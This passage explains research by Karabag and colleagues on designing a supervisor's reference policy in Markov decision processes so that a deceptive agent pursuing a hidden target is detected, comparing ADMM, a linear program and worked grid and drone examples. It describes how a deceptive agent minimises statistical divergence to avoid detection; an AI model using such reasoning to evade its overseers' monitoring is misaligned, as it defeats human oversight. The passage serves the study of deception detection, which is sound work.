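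The supervisor can now maximize over reference policies and dual variables together. But the combined problem is still nonconvex because it contains products such as p·exp(μ), in which the supervisor's choice multiplies a function of a dual variable. A standard solver may therefore stop at a local optimum.

The other method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), splits the problem by state. It starts from arbitrary occupation measures for the supervisor and the agent, then repeats three steps:

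1. In each state separately, it solves a small problem in which the supervisor maximizes and the agent minimizes the divergence arising there. Both pay a penalty for moving away from the current overall plan.
2. The solutions for different states usually don't fit together, so it replaces them with nearby occupation measures that satisfy the flow and task constraints.
3. It adds the remaining mismatch in each state to a running total, which changes the penalties in the next round.

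With four actions per state, each small problem involves only four occupation measures for the supervisor and four for the agent, regardless of the grid's size. But these problems are still nonconvex, and Karabag and colleagues note that no known convergence result covers this use of the method.

### The linear program

The third method avoids the nonconvexity by maximizing a lower bound on the divergence. By the coin-flip bound, the agent's divergence is at least d(ν‖p), where p is the reference policy's probability of reaching the agent's target. This bound rises as p falls, so the supervisor solves a linear program that minimizes p subject to the constraints set by its own tasks.

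If the supervisor can reduce p to zero, the agent's divergence is infinite and no reference policy could be better. The linear program also finds the best policy whenever the agent can attain the coin-flip bound against every reference policy. The agent can do this in the four-state MDP because adding γ to any reference policy leaves the proportions of s₁ and s₂ unchanged.

In the example with q₁ and q₂, the linear program gives the wrong answer. The reference policy reaches the agent's target with probability 0.4 under α and 0.3 under β, so the supervisor chooses β and gets a divergence of 1.22 instead of 1.30. The program measures only whether a run reaches the target, which leaves out how rarely α leads to q₂. Adjusting β in small steps doesn't help either, because β is a local maximum.

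The loss can be much larger. If the probability that α leads to q₂ were below about 0.037 instead of 0.08, with the difference going to q₃, β would no longer even be a local maximum, but the linear program would still select it. At a probability of 0.001, the supervisor would get 1.22 instead of 3.93.

Whether α is the better choice depends on which errors the supervisor can accept. The deceptive agent never reaches q₃, so if the supervisor watches three runs and flags every agent that avoids q₃, it catches all deceptive agents. If it flags only those that also reach q₂ at least twice, it misses 35 percent of deceptive agents.

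| Reference policy | Divergence | False alarms with no misses | False alarms with 35% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | 1.30 | 6.4% | 0.67% |
| Always β | 1.22 | 2.7% | 1.35% |

For any number of runs n, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 0.4ⁿ under α and 0.3ⁿ under β, so a supervisor that wants to minimize this sum should always choose β. If it instead caps misses at 10 percent, α's larger divergence eventually makes α better, but only after roughly 140 runs, according to the two-term expansion of the error rate. By then, false alarms are negligible under both policies. In this example, β is therefore more useful despite its smaller divergence, unless the supervisor is willing to miss a large share of deceptive agents.

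### A 4-by-4 grid

Karabag and colleagues tested ADMM on a small grid with the same random moves as the 20-by-20 one. The agent starts in the top left corner, and a run ends when it reaches the green cell. Every policy reaches that cell with probability 1, so the task does not restrict the supervisor's choice of reference policy. The agent wants to pass through one of several red cells with probability 0.3.

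Over the iterations, the reference policy moves away from the red cells. After a few dozen, the divergence is close to its limit of 0.150. The linear program also gives a reference policy with a divergence of 0.150.

This agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that 0.150 is the maximum. A local search and the linear program can both end at the same inferior policy, as they can with β in the example above.

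For each iteration, the researchers also plotted the divergence for the agent's current policy and the divergence for the best deceptive policy against the current reference policy. When the first suddenly rose, the second fell. The reference policy was then tuned to mistakes in an agent's policy that was not yet optimal, which made it weaker against a better agent. A supervisor that stops the algorithm early should therefore evaluate its reference policy by solving the agent's convex program rather than rely on the divergence that the algorithm reports.

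Even with the best reference policy found, which has a divergence of 0.150, the first-order estimate is that the supervisor needs about 31 runs to catch the agent. The coin-flip bound also implies that, at this divergence, an honest agent passes through a red cell in at least 10 percent of runs. The supervisor can't reduce this rate much further by choosing different actions, since every action moves the agent in each available direction with probability at least 0.1.

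### The price of a strict reference policy

A supervisor can usually make deviation easier to detect by making the reference policy less random. On the 20-by-20 grid, the agent's divergence was nearly twice as high under the stricter of two reference policies. But the supervisor may want randomness for exploration or robustness.

In the drone example, the supervisor might want some slow legs to learn how slow flight affects the battery. The table is for the case where the supervisor sees the flight mode and the operator flies slowly on 40 percent of legs.

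| Slow legs under the reference policy | Expected number in 50 legs | Operator's divergence per leg | Legs to expose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.105 | 44 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.311 | 15 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.556 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.175 | 4 |
| None | 0 | infinite | the first slow leg |

With a strict policy, the supervisor exposes the operator quickly but learns almost nothing about slow flight.

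With a strict reference policy, the supervisor's conclusions also depend on its model being exactly right. Suppose the drone switches itself to slow mode on one leg in a thousand because of a fault the supervisor doesn't know about. If the supervisor treats every slow leg as proof of deviation, it will wrongly accuse an honest operator on about 5 percent of 50-leg routes. It can correct this by including the fault in R. The dishonest operator's divergence then drops from infinity to about 2.1 per leg, which still exposes him in about two legs.

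The supervisor can avoid some of the drawbacks of a strict reference policy by making the random choices itself. Under a random reference policy, the operator makes these choices and the supervisor never sees how. If the supervisor instead draws the slow legs before takeoff and gives the operator a schedule, the drone can still fly slowly on 10 percent of legs, but a single unscheduled slow leg proves that the operator deviated. The benefit is smaller when the supervisor sees only arrival times, because the schedule then raises the operator's divergence only from 0.021 to 0.025 per leg.

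A reference policy that avoids the agent's target may also take longer to complete the supervisor's task. Karabag and colleagues constrain only the probability of completing the task, so their formulation does not penalize detours. A supervisor that cares about time could limit the expected length of a run. This constraint is linear in the occupation measures, so the problem would remain a linear program.

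### When the supervisor does not know the agent's goal

All of these methods require the supervisor to know the agent's target set G. To solve the exact problem, the supervisor must also know the required probability ν. The linear program does not use ν, because a smaller p raises the coin-flip bound for every ν above p.

A supervisor that is wrong about the agent's goal may choose a reference policy that helps the agent. In the example with q₁ and q₂, suppose the supervisor prescribes α because it thinks the agent must reach one of the two states in every run. If the agent instead wants to reach q₁ in at least 30 percent of runs, it can follow α with zero divergence, since α leads there with probability 0.32. If the supervisor had prescribed β, the agent would have had to diverge from it by about 0.072.

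If the supervisor has a list of possible targets, it can extend the linear program to minimize the largest of the reference policy's probabilities of reaching them. This maximizes the worst-case coin-flip bound, provided the agent would require the same probability of success for each target. Like the single-target program, the extended program may not account for differences in how the agent reaches a target.

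Karabag and colleagues leave for future work the case where the supervisor must learn the agent's goal before designing a reference policy. They also plan to study several malicious agents that cooperate. *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (2024) studies deception by a team and minimizes the largest divergence of any member, but it treats the members' reference policies as given.
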